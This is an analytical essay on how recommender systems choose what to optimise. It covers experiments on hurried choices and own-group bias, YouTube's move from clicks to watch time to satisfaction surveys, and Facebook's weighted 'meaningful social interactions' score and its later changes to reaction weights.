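*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) compares systems that learn from quick choices with systems that learn from careful ones, focusing on one unwanted impulse, favouring people of one's own group. If this impulse is strongest when people choose quickly, systems that learn from quick choices should favour the viewer's own group more.

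The researchers first tested this with films. Participants picked four films from a list in which a stranger recommended each one, and the researchers randomly assigned the strangers names that signalled race and gender. Some participants had 5 minutes and a clock that showed the milliseconds passing. Others had 15 minutes and were told that this was plenty. Among 981 people, those in a hurry were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender's name signalled their own group, compared with 1.4 points for the unhurried group. The researchers then trained a separate ranking model on each set of choices. The model trained on hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the others, while the model trained on unhurried choices ranked them about 1 place higher.

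A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave less clear results. Own-group favouritism was 0.5 points in the hurried condition and 0.8 in the unhurried one, and neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. The ranking models still ranked the men's own group higher, by 3.3 and 1.9 places respectively. Agan and colleagues explain that a model averages over many choices, which removes noise, and that ranking can turn a small difference in predicted clicks into several places. A feed can magnify a faint tendency this way, but it would also magnify a chance difference in the training data, so the second experiment adds little support.

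The researchers also audited Facebook. In the United States, 662 users shared their screens and rated, from 1 to 7, how much they wanted to see each friend's post among the first 60 in their News Feed. Among posts that a user rated equally, those from friends of the user's own race ranked 1.19 places higher on average. The gap remained for friends who weren't family. In India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims among 200 users, the difference was 1.11 places. They found no such difference in People You May Know, Facebook's list of suggested friends, where users reported choosing more carefully.

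A smaller group of 104 Americans gives the most direct comparison of behaviour with preference. Friends of the user's own race wrote 44.7% of the ten posts that users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten in the feed, and 59.9% of the last ten that users had reacted to or commented on. The feed may partly explain the last figure, since people can react only to posts they have seen. Agan and colleagues acknowledge that the two Facebook systems differ in more than how carefully people use them. The audit therefore shows that the ranking does not match what users say they want, and that quick behaviour is a plausible cause.

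### Can people's answers be trusted?

Such comparisons assume that people tell the truth about what they want. A defender of revealed preference can reply that surveys invite flattering answers. People say they want investigative journalism and then watch dog videos, and perhaps the videos are what they really wanted. Clicking at least takes a little time, whereas a flattering answer requires no sacrifice.

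*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports a study of 20 American social media users aged 19 to 24. Each had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as usual. They then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them to show how much similar content they would like in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but didn't engage with those sources any more than with low-quality ones. Here "quality" mainly means reliability, as rated by the company NewsGuard.

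The coins force people to choose, since a coin given to science news can't also go to a partisan meme page, but people can still be tempted to make choices that look good. So in the interviews that followed, Kim and colleagues asked participants to design a feed for someone else. Participants picked one of three invented people (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative), said what values should guide that person's feed, and arranged posts from a stock of 15. They put reliable sources near the top, and their feeds were even less similar to a ranking by total engagement than randomly ordered feeds were.

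People designing a feed for an invented person don't have to defend their own habits, but they may prescribe a feed that they wouldn't stick to themselves. The feeds participants designed were about as politically mixed as the engagement-ranked feed, whereas the feed that Milli and colleagues built from what Twitter users wanted for themselves seemed to contain more posts that agreed with the reader. Kim and colleagues also left out four people who showed no gap between coins and behaviour, because they wanted to study how people explain the gap, so their results can't show how common it is.

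The Facebook audit deals differently with the risk that users give answers that make them look good. Agan and colleagues didn't tell users that the study concerned race, and none of the 50 they asked to guess its purpose mentioned race. To hide a preference for their own group, users would have had to keep count of their ratings across dozens of posts. This is fairly convincing. The researchers also argue, less convincingly, that flattering answers should have distorted the results for suggested friends in the same way. For suggested friends, they asked how familiar each person was, not how much the user wanted to see them, and few people would feel any need to lie about familiarity.

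The experiment with limits is the better answer to the objection that people flatter themselves when they say what they want, because it records what they do. A limit is inconvenient each time it closes an app, yet most participants kept theirs for weeks after learning what the limits were like. Anyone who defends clicks because they trust choices over words therefore has to account for the choices people make in advance as well as those they make with the app open.

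### Light entertainment and the charge of paternalism

The choices people make in advance don't necessarily show what they really want. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that they do, but note that one could also say a person has two inconsistent sets of preferences. People can also misjudge in advance what they will want. Someone who saves three documentaries for the evening and then watches a comedy may have realised that the plan was too ambitious. A feed that kept recommending the documentaries anyway would be worse and more irritating.

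Judging items by what people would think on reflection doesn't rule out the comedy or justify treating everyone as an addict. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that about 42% of participants didn't want to change how long they used their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth. Self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes of phone use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%, so any rule that treated all participants alike would be wrong for many of them.

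People can also overuse social media and still benefit greatly from it. The brief puts the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year for American social media users, and cites estimates that a single platform gives them between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year beyond what they pay. These figures rest on strong assumptions, and the experiment predates the boom in short videos, but the estimates still make it hard to argue that people would be better off without the apps.

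The charge of paternalism has more force against a company that decides what is good for its users than against one that asks them, or that gives weight to the choices they make when nothing is tempting them. A company that ranks by clicks also decides something for its users, because it chooses which of their actions to act on. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues want algorithms that "improve decisions while preserving agency". The experiment with limits included one way to do this. Some participants who reached a limit could extend it only after waiting 2, 5 or 20 minutes, so they decided after some of the temptation had passed.

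The policy brief also suggests a way to separate addictive features from merely engaging ones without judging the content. Both kinds increase the time people spend, so time alone can't distinguish them. But people choosing in advance would want to allow themselves more of an engaging feature and restrict an addictive one. Allcott and colleagues say that both regulators and courts need more research on this distinction.

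## YouTube's move from clicks to watch time to surveys

YouTube adopted watch time to solve a problem with clicks, and later added surveys because watch time didn't show whether people were glad they had watched. Most of the figures on these changes come from YouTube or its staff, and outsiders have checked few of them.

### What went wrong with clicks

In 2008 YouTube ranked videos by popularity and showed everyone the same "Trending" page. According to *On YouTube's recommendation system*, YouTube's own history of its ranking, few people watched those videos, and most viewing came from searches and links on other sites. The company then began matching people with others who had similar viewing habits.

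Cristos Goodrow took charge of search and recommendations in early 2011, when his team valued views above everything else. In Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), he describes how the engineers set a machine-learning system to maximise clicks. Views shot up, which at first looked like a success. Then the team noticed people hopping quickly between videos. Someone who searched for footage of a fight might click on a picture of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. The viewer would then try another video, perhaps several, and the system counted each click as a success.

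A viewer who needed five attempts to find the fight produced five times as many views as one who found it on the first. In a search like this, more clicks mean worse recommendations, so a system that maximises clicks scores higher when it fails viewers, as long as they keep trying.

### The switch to watch time

In March 2012, YouTube told creators in *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* that time watched would become the leading signal, although clicks would still count. It compared ranking by clicks to suggesting a television programme because many people had briefly flipped to its channel.

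Views fell by about 20% in a day, but Goodrow told Business Insider that just as many people kept visiting the site and that watch time rose significantly. By May average watch time was four minutes, up from one minute a year earlier. One creator, whose videos Goodrow said were misleading, phoned to say that he had quit his job to make videos and could no longer pay his mortgage.

Views may have fallen because people were opening fewer videos they didn't want, but a worse recommender could also have caused the drop. The rise in watch time is weak evidence of an improvement, because the new ranking was built to increase watch time. The steady number of visits is slightly stronger evidence, though it shows only that the change didn't drive people away.

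YouTube explained its reasoning later in 2012, in *Why We Focus on Watch Time*. The company took longer watching as a sign that viewers were happier with what they had found. It also expected more watching to bring in more revenue, and said it had a lot of growing to do because households still spent several hours a day watching television. The ranking favoured videos that lengthened the whole visit, including whatever the viewer watched afterwards. This reasoning works for the man looking for a fight, but not for someone who is still watching an hour after deciding to stop.

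People were then watching over 4 billion hours a month, or roughly 130 million a day. YouTube's managers set an internal target of a billion hours a day, more than seven times as much. Business Insider put daily viewing above 300 million hours in late 2014 and above 500 million by mid-2015. The introduction to the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Cristos Goodrow* gives a later figure of over a billion.

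The target made watch time a company-wide goal as well as a ranking signal. Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’*, report that YouTube uses its corporate metrics to guide most business and technical decisions, including how it pays staff. Critics inside and outside the company said the focus on watch time had rewarded outlandish and offensive videos.

### How the 2016 system predicted watch time

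By 2016, YouTube ranked videos with neural networks. In the system Covington and colleagues at Google described, one network narrows millions of videos to a few hundred, and a second scores those videos using hundreds of features (summarised in The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations*, 2016). The engineers had found explicit ratings too sparse to train on and admitted that they rarely observed whether viewers were satisfied, so they had to model "noisy implicit feedback signals".

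The second network learns from impressions, the occasions when YouTube showed someone a video's title and thumbnail. An impression is a positive example if the person clicked and a negative one if not. The network uses logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, but weights each positive example by the time the person spent watching and gives each negative example a weight of 1.

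Suppose that N similar impressions lead to k clicks, and the people who click watch for T₁, T₂, … Tₖ minutes. Ordinary logistic regression would estimate the odds of a click, which are k / (N − k). With the weights, the estimate becomes

(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₖ) / (N − k)

The expected watch time per impression is the same total divided by N. When clicks are rare, N − k nearly equals N, so the odds nearly equal the expected watch time. At a click rate of 2% the odds are about 2% too high, but at 50% they would be double the expected watch time. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* gives a fuller derivation.

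The table applies the method to three invented videos, each with 1,000 impressions.

| Video | Clicks | Minutes watched per click | Minutes per impression | Learned odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real match highlights | 20 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.102 |
| Misleading title, viewers leave quickly | 60 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.064 |
| Misleading title, viewers stay a little longer | 60 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.128 |

Ranking by clicks puts both misleading videos above the highlights. Ranking by watch time drops the one that people leave quickly, but the other still comes first because three times as many people click on it and they stay for two minutes before giving up. Ranking by watch time demotes clickbait only if people leave fast enough to cancel out the extra clicks.

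Tubefilter's *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm* (2017), written by the head of a video agency, concludes that creators still needed a great thumbnail and title. It also quotes YouTube's engineers, who describe the final ranking as "generally a simple function of expected watch time per impression" and constantly adjusted it using A/B tests. They trained the system on all viewing, including videos embedded on other sites, because a system trained only on its own recommendations would rarely recommend anything new.

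### Why minutes favour long videos

Watch time depends on a video's length as well as the viewer's interest. Someone mildly interested in an hour-long documentary might watch ten minutes of it, which is more time than anyone can spend on a single viewing of a four-minute repair guide. Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, studied this effect at Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with more than 320 million daily users. In a sample of over 20 billion records, people watched longer videos for longer. Over 11 months, as Kuaishou tried to raise watch time, the app showed more and more long videos.

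Zhan and colleagues argue that YouTube's training method makes the problem worse. Long videos tend to be watched for longer and so get larger weights, and the network learns to predict them well at the expense of short ones. The system then recommends more long videos and collects more data about them.

Their correction sorts videos into groups of similar length and, within each group, replaces minutes watched with a percentile. Watching three minutes of a half-hour video might be at the 20th percentile for its group, while watching all of a two-minute video might be at the 95th. The network learns to predict these percentiles, so long videos no longer dominate the training.

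In a 24-hour test, each version of the ranking went to 5% of Kuaishou's users, more than 15 million people. Compared with predicting minutes directly, the correction raised total watch time by 0.75%, and an adapted version of YouTube's method raised it by 0.18%. A change of this kind usually raises it by about 0.1%. Likes, follows, shares and comments did not change significantly under the correction.

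The correction improves predictions of watch time but does much less to make watch time a better sign of quality. Before ranking videos, the system converts each percentile back into minutes. In the example, the half-hour video gets three minutes and the short one gets two, so the long video still ranks higher even though the viewer barely started it. Zhan and colleagues deliberately kept this advantage because people spend longer on long videos. They also judged their method a success because people watched more.

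The size of the effect at YouTube is unclear. Kuaishou plays videos full screen without waiting for a click, and YouTube told creators in 2012 that making a video longer might not help, because it is harder to hold people's attention for longer. *Generate the browsing process for short-video recommendation* (2025) objects more broadly that YouTube's 2016 method assumes interest rises in proportion to watch time. Researchers were still proposing corrections for biased watch-time predictions in *DADF* (2026).

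### Asking viewers again

Jim McFadden, a YouTube engineer, became interested in satisfaction after watching a commencement speech by the novelist David Foster Wallace. Nothing in YouTube's data showed how much he had liked it. He also worried that too many people felt their nightly hours of sports highlights, comedy clips and make-up tutorials were a waste. *YouTube sharpens how it recommends videos despite fears of isolating users* (Arab News, 2017) tells this story and reports that YouTube was surveying nearly 10% of its users. One version of the survey asked people to rate a video they had recently seen on a five-step scale, from "one of the best" to "one of the worst".

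According to that report, the survey answers began to affect recommendations in January 2017, but a YouTube spokeswoman told Bergen and Shaw that the system had changed in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction". Maximising viewing time was still the chief goal in late 2017. By then, recommendations accounted for 70% of all watch time, up from 40% in early 2014.

YouTube later described a measure called "valued watchtime". A survey asks viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and only time spent watching videos rated four or five stars counts. Most viewers never answer a survey about most videos, so YouTube trains a model on the answers it has to predict the missing ratings. It tests the predictions against answers kept out of the training.

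YouTube hasn't published how these predictions enter the ranking. If it simply multiplied watch time by the predicted chance of a high rating, a video that people watch for 20 minutes with a 40% chance would count as 8 valued minutes. A video that people watch for 12 minutes with a 90% chance would count as 10.8 and rank above it, although it would rank below it on raw watch time.

Surveys come much closer to measuring whether a video was worth someone's time. They also bring back the star ratings that YouTube had dropped years earlier, when nearly every rating was a five, but YouTube now chooses whom to ask instead of waiting for volunteers. People can still ignore the survey, so the answers held back for testing come only from those who replied. If people who ignore surveys tend to be less satisfied, the model could predict the held-back answers accurately and still overestimate how satisfied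 everyone else is.

Another problem is that fans rate their favourite channels highly. The researcher Becca Lewis told Bergen and Shaw that the five latest videos from Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. People also sometimes organise to give a video bad ratings. These problems matter most if the aim is accuracy or public benefit. Even a survey that measures satisfaction correctly can record approval of false videos. Goodrow conceded in 2017 that people will report satisfaction with all sorts of things, including videos claiming that the moon landing was a hoax.

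### Combining several goals

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (2019), by Zhao and colleagues at Google, starts from the view that no single behaviour reflects how useful a video is to the viewer. It describes a YouTube ranking system that predicts both engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and satisfaction, such as likes and ratings, then combines the predictions into one score.

When one network is trained to make all the predictions, a change that improves its predictions of clicks may worsen its predictions of ratings. Zhao and colleagues therefore divided part of the network into "experts" and gave each prediction its own mixture of them. A smaller network estimates how much of a video's popularity comes from its position on the screen, since people click more on videos near the top. Without this correction, the system would treat clicks caused by its own earlier rankings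 as evidence of what viewers prefer.

Live tests of the system showed substantial improvements. It predicts both viewing time and ratings, and could favour either, depending on weights that the design leaves open. Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, therefore reads too much into this work when it cites it to argue that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being.

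Bergen and Shaw reported that by 2019 YouTube had introduced an internal metric called "quality watch time", but people familiar with the plans said the company had not yet decided how the metric would work.

### When human raters overrule viewers

YouTube limits recommendations of some kinds of video without relying on what viewers do or say. In 2011 it began using software to keep racy and violent videos out of recommendations. In 2015 it demoted sensational tabloid videos after noticing them on home pages. In 2019 it extended this to "borderline" content, such as conspiracy theories and false cures, which comes close to breaking the site's rules.

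Human evaluators follow published guidelines to judge whether a video is inaccurate, deceptive, intolerant or harmful. YouTube trains a model to imitate their judgements and applies it to every video. Evaluators also rate how authoritative news and information videos are, and YouTube promotes those with high scores.

YouTube reports that the 2019 change cut watch time on borderline content in the United States by 70%, counting only videos it recommended to people who didn't subscribe to the channel. Subscribers could still get these videos as recommendations, and anyone could reach them through search or links, so total viewing may have fallen by much less. The figure also depends on how YouTube defines borderline content. If the company counted these videos with the same model that demoted them, the figure would leave out any that the model missed. Dartmouth's *(Mis)Information Overload*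 notes that nobody had independently verified the reported decline.

YouTube says that demoting tabloid videos raised total watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with leaving them alone. That is a large effect if YouTube's ranking changes are similar to Kuaishou's, where 0.1% is typical. The ranking favoured these videos because it predicted that people would watch them, yet people watched more of YouTube when they saw fewer of them. Perhaps the videos added a few minutes of watch time on the day but made people less likely to come back.

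If the figure is right, at least some low-quality content was bad for engagement as well as for viewers, and YouTube could have removed it by measuring watch time over a longer period. The result doesn't show that what is good for engagement is usually good for viewers, because YouTube chose to publicise it, gave no margin of error, and didn't say how the much broader demotion of borderline content affected total watch time.

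YouTube also says it has seen no evidence that borderline videos are more engaging on average, and that flat-earth videos get far fewer views than videos saying the Earth is round. Facebook reported that posts close to breaking its own rules were more engaging on average. Even if YouTube is right about the average, a personalised feed could still increase watch time by showing flat-earth videos mainly to the few people who would watch them for hours.

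### Did recommendations lead people to extremism?

The best-known accusation against YouTube is that its recommendations led people down "rabbit holes", from ordinary videos to steadily more extreme ones. This is hard to test because the system bases its recommendations on what people have watched, so the effect of the recommendations is difficult to separate from what people were already looking for.

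Early audits looked only at what YouTube recommended. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) covers several of these audits, whose results were mixed. Ledwich and Zaitsev traced recommendations among 800 political channels and found that they favoured mainstream media and politically neutral content. But they didn't log in, so they couldn't see what the system would recommend to someone with a history of watching extreme videos. Another audit in the survey found a filter bubble, in which the system mostly recommended content that people already agreed with, especially if they leaned right.

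*YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) audits ideological bias in YouTube's recommendations. Audits in which bots or people follow recommendations by a fixed rule have generally found that this leads to ideologically biased suggestions, but real people don't choose videos that way. Researchers who tracked real users over many months found that, on average, viewing of radical content didn't rise over time or during longer sessions. It was correlated with what the same people read and watched elsewhere.

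*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) combined the browsing records of 1,181 Americans in 2020 with surveys of their attitudes. A small group who already had high levels of racial and gender resentment did most of the viewing of extremist channels, and of "alternative" channels that can lead towards them. Many subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. *Study suggests most people watching extremist videos on YouTube* (2023) reports that 1.7% of viewers accounted for about 80% of the viewing of such content.

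This is good evidence that recommendations seldom introduced people to extremist channels in 2020. It isn't evidence that YouTube's 2019 changes were the reason, because Chen and colleagues had no comparable records from before the changes. It also doesn't clear the company of blame. In Newswise's *Subscriptions fuel extreme YouTube video views*, Nyhan warns that YouTube was still hosting these videos for free and "funneling" them to subscribers.

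A later experiment separated the viewer's choices from the system's more directly. Researchers had four bots watch the same videos as a real person, so that YouTube would treat all four alike. One bot then kept copying the person, while the others followed simple rules, such as always playing the top suggestion or picking a random video from the home page. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the person had chosen, and the difference was largest for heavy viewers of partisan content. This experiment also came after the 2019 changes, so it didn't measure the effect of recommendations in the years when watch time was the main signal and YouTube had fewer limits on borderline content.

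Even if YouTube's recommendations were proven to lead people down a rabbit hole to extremist videos, that would be a different failure from the one YouTube found in 2011, where people who clicked on a fake fight video didn't get what they wanted. Someone who subscribes to an extremist channel may want those videos and give them five stars, so better surveys wouldn't reduce this kind of harm. YouTube uses human raters to deal with it.

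### What YouTube says it optimises now

YouTube now says it aims for long-term satisfaction. Todd Beaupré, its senior director of growth and discovery, said in Search Engine Journal's *How YouTube’s Recommendation System Works In 2025* that the company tries to understand how viewers "feel about the time they're spending" as well as what they do. To do this, it uses likes, dislikes and survey answers. Clicks and watch time still matter. YouTube has also added large language models so that the system can learn what a video is like as well as who tends to watch it.

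YouTube's description was much the same in 2026. OutlierKit's *YouTube Satisfaction Signals*, a guide from a company that sells tools to creators, quotes a YouTube help page on using surveys to understand "satisfaction, not just watch time". Another of its guides, *Which YouTube Metric Matters Most?*, quotes YouTube as saying the mix of signals varies between people and devices. For example, time spent might matter more on a television, and likes more on a phone, where the button is easier to press.

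Unlike X, YouTube has never published the weights its ranking system uses, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much watch time it would give up for a better survey answer.

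## Facebook's weighted engagement score

Like YouTube, Facebook first used time spent on content to correct its click-based ranking. In 2018 it made a points system central to its ranking, with points for likes, emoji reactions, reshares and comments. Combining signals improves a feed when their errors are independent, but Facebook gave by far the most points to longer comments, which people write when they are furious as well as when they are delighted.

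### Two ways of detecting clickbait

In August 2014 Facebook promised to show fewer links with "click-baiting" headlines. *News Feed FYI* (El-Arini and Tang, 2014) defined these as headlines that encourage people to click without telling them much about what they will see. Such links ranked high because they got a lot of clicks. Yet PBS reported that 80% of respondents to a Facebook survey preferred posts that helped them decide whether to read the whole article.

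To detect clickbait, Facebook measured how long people stayed away after clicking a link. If they came straight back, they probably hadn't found what they wanted. The company did not look for telltale wording, according to Nieman Lab, a Harvard site about journalism. Digiday, a trade publication, objected that the measure might hurt publishers who deliver news efficiently. Someone who learns the result of a vote from the first sentence and leaves satisfied looks the same in the data as someone who was misled by the link.

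Over the next two years Facebook tried other measures of time, including how long people spent reading articles inside the feed (Fortune, 2016). In August 2016 it turned to the headlines themselves, with a change announced in *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed* (Peysakhovich and Hendrix, 2016). According to eWeek, Facebook first sorted tens of thousands of headlines by whether each one withheld information that changed what the story seemed to be about, and whether it exaggerated. It then built software to recognise phrases common in clickbait headlines and the sites that often published them. Nieman Lab reported that a later version scored withholding and exaggeration separately and judged individual posts.

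A headline classifier is the kind of signal that helped most in the invented catalogue, because clickbait scores badly on it. But publishers can evade it by avoiding the listed phrases, and it has no effect on posts that provoke arguments under honest headlines.

### From time spent to interactions

In January 2018, Adam Mosseri, then head of Facebook's News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that the feed would give priority to posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people". Posts from friends and family would get more space and those from publishers and brands less, according to Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’* (2018).

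Zuckerberg justified the change by citing research on well-being. He said it had found that passively consuming media, particularly video, was not as good for people as interacting with each other. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable. Even if the research was right, it supported contact with other people, and comments are only a proxy for such contact, because people quarrelling under a news story can write many comments without becoming closer.

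In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found from internal documents that Facebook also had a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, original posts had been declining for years, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site. The two motives are compatible. In a training video, one employee argued that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them.

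### A month to choose the weights

Facebook called its new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and chose the first weights in little more than a month. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes the process, drawing on an internal note from December 2017. The company surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also ran experiments that gave some people's posts a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts those people would write.

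The weights therefore partly reflect what encourages people to keep posting. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society pointed out that the note doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. Someone can value getting comments from friends without wanting to read whatever gets the most comments.

These were the points for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
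|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction (love, haha, wow, sad or angry) | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 according to Metz, 30 according to Hagey and Horwitz |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it contained at least five different words or similar units, so "You are a complete idiot" qualified but "Congratulations!" did not. Facebook then adjusted the points for how close the people were, multiplying by 0.5 if their only connection was a shared group and by 0.3 if they were strangers. This adjustment fitted the survey, in which people cared more about whom they interacted with than the type of interaction.

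Suppose two posts each reach 1,000 people. The first is a photograph of a new baby, which gets 200 likes, 10 love reactions and 5 significant comments:

200 + (10 × 5) + (5 × 30) = 400 points

The second blames a political party for a local crime. It gets 10 likes and 10 angry reactions, and four people write 20 significant comments between them:

10 + (10 × 5) + (20 × 30) = 660 points

The argument scores higher than the baby, although at most 24 people reacted to it in any way and at least 200 reacted to the baby. It would score higher whenever a significant comment was worth more than about 13 points.

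The adjustment for closeness can reverse this. If the people arguing are all strangers, the second post gets only 198 points, and if they share a group it gets 330. Points for arguments between friends or relatives are not reduced, so a family row could still outscore family news.

Facebook used these points both to decide what the feed should encourage and to judge whether its changes were working. A bad weight could therefore rank the wrong posts higher and make the result look like a success.

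### What staff found

The change worked by the company's own metrics. Tests in August 2018 showed that it slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but according to a 2019 note seen by Metz, the change increased the time people spent looking at their feeds. The two accounts may be based on different measures.

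Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many felt that the quality of their feeds had decreased. This is the internal finding that comes closest to measuring whether posts were worth people's time, but Hagey and Horwitz don't give the figures. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, which suggests that favouring close friends was a better idea than rewarding comments and reshares.

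That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the ranking was rewarding divisive content. His example was a BuzzFeed list called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". People had shared it 13,000 times and left 16,000 comments, many of them criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti had a business interest in the ranking, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year.

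In November 2018 a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative. The researcher then checked 13 other popular publishers and sites and found that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed. The comments may not have caused the clicks, since a provocative story can attract both. Either way, a score that rewards clicks and comments will favour the story for both.

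Facebook's weighting of emoji reactions had a similar problem. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, report that Facebook began counting each emoji reaction as five likes in 2017, on the theory that choosing an emoji showed stronger feeling. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* quotes a staff member's early warning that this could produce a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content". In 2019 data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on low-quality political news, political misinformation and anti-vaccine posts. "Haha" and "wow" reactions were also more common on toxic content and misinformation.

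Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* argues that coverage of these findings misled readers, because love reactions were also worth five points. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that people used "love" far more often than "angry". An internal document from 2020 gives weekly totals of 63 billion likes, 11 billion love reactions and 429 million angry ones. At the original weights, those would be worth 63 billion, 55 billion and 2.1 billion points, so angry reactions would make up less than 2% of the total.

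The objection is correct, and it refutes the idea that Facebook valued anger above affection. But the weight could still do harm even if angry reactions were a small share of the total. In the bait catalogue, ten bad items in a thousand were enough to ruin the top of the ranking. Angry reactions were also concentrated on the posts that Facebook's staff most wanted to limit, and each reaction gave those posts five extra points.

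Reshares had the closest link with false posts. Staff wrote that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares". Political parties also told staff that the new ranking had changed what they posted. One Polish party's social media team, quoted in an internal report of April 2019, estimated that the change had taken its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said they felt trapped in negative campaigning, and researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. The Polish team's account is somewhat more credible because it is specific and unflattering to the party, although parties may find it convenient to blame Facebook for their own attacks.

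### Scores without a ceiling

Facebook also demoted posts that its software judged harmful, often by cutting their ranking scores in half. In 2019 a data scientist found that this could fail because the scores had no upper limit. According to Merrill and Oremus, an average post scored a few hundred, but a few posts scored as much as a billion.

Halving a score of a billion leaves 500 million, still enough to reach the top of any feed. The score would have to be halved 21 times to fall to about 477, roughly the score of an ordinary post. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working."

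Facebook wanted people to broadcast live video, so it multiplied the weight of live videos by as much as 600. An internal document blamed this for the very rapid spread of several low-quality videos. After the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, the company capped the multiplier at 60.

### Cutting the reaction weights

Facebook lowered the reaction weights in steps:

| Date | Love | Angry |
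|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 2 | 0 |

Staff had proposed treating the reactions differently in 2019, but the company dropped the plan at the last minute because it was reluctant to rank one emotion above another. It reconsidered after further research found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their posts. Staff also considered public perception when choosing the new weight. Metz quotes a July 2020 document in which they asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

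After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, while their activity on the site didn't change. Merrill and Oremus don't report the size of these effects. Facebook also changed other weights around the same time, so the change to the angry reaction may not explain all of the improvement. Single-character comments, such as a full stop, had been worth 15 likes each and now counted for nothing, which removed an easy way to game the ranking.

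The new weights would not have changed the order of the two invented posts. If a significant comment was still worth 30 points, the baby post would score 370 and the argument post 610. Nearly all of the argument post's points came from its comments, so removing the angry reaction from the score would mainly affect posts that people got angry about without writing much.

### Removing predicted reshares

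Facebook made a larger change to how it ranked posts about politics and health. The ranking included a prediction called "downstream MSI", which raised a post in someone's feed if people further along the chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. A woman who didn't want to discuss an article about vaccines might see it near the top of her feed because strangers would probably argue about it if she shared it. Their arguments would be weak evidence of whether she would find the article worth reading.

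In early tests, reducing this prediction's influence helped limit the spread of false content, and Facebook removed the prediction for civic and health posts in spring 2020. The size of the effect isn't public. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal announcement that is now public, mentions "proven effects on misinformation" and sets out a plan to test removing the prediction for all posts. Facebook planned the test partly because the software for identifying civic posts missed many of them in countries at risk of violence.

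The planned test was to last a month and cover most of the highest-risk countries, excluding the United States. Three groups, together making up 3% of users, would each get a different change, and another 1% would serve as a control. Staff wanted to try removing the downstream prediction, slowing down posts that were spreading quickly, and demoting posts that people had reshared more than once. None of these methods requires anyone to judge whether a post is true. A comment under the announcement said that demoting repeated reshares had already reduced inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia.

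Zuckerberg was reluctant to go further. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, presented the wider change to him and summarised his position in April 2020: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." This made the change very hard to justify, because it was meant to stop rewarding some comments and reshares and was therefore likely to lower MSI, which counted them.

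In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, explained that the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

### The company's reply

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, disputed much of this account. Nick Clegg, its vice president of global affairs, accused the newspaper in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021) of "deliberate mischaracterizations" and of attributing false motives to Facebook's leaders and employees. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because the ranking had already used likes, comments and shares. She said that significant research had led to the metric and that Facebook had run three separate tests before launching it.

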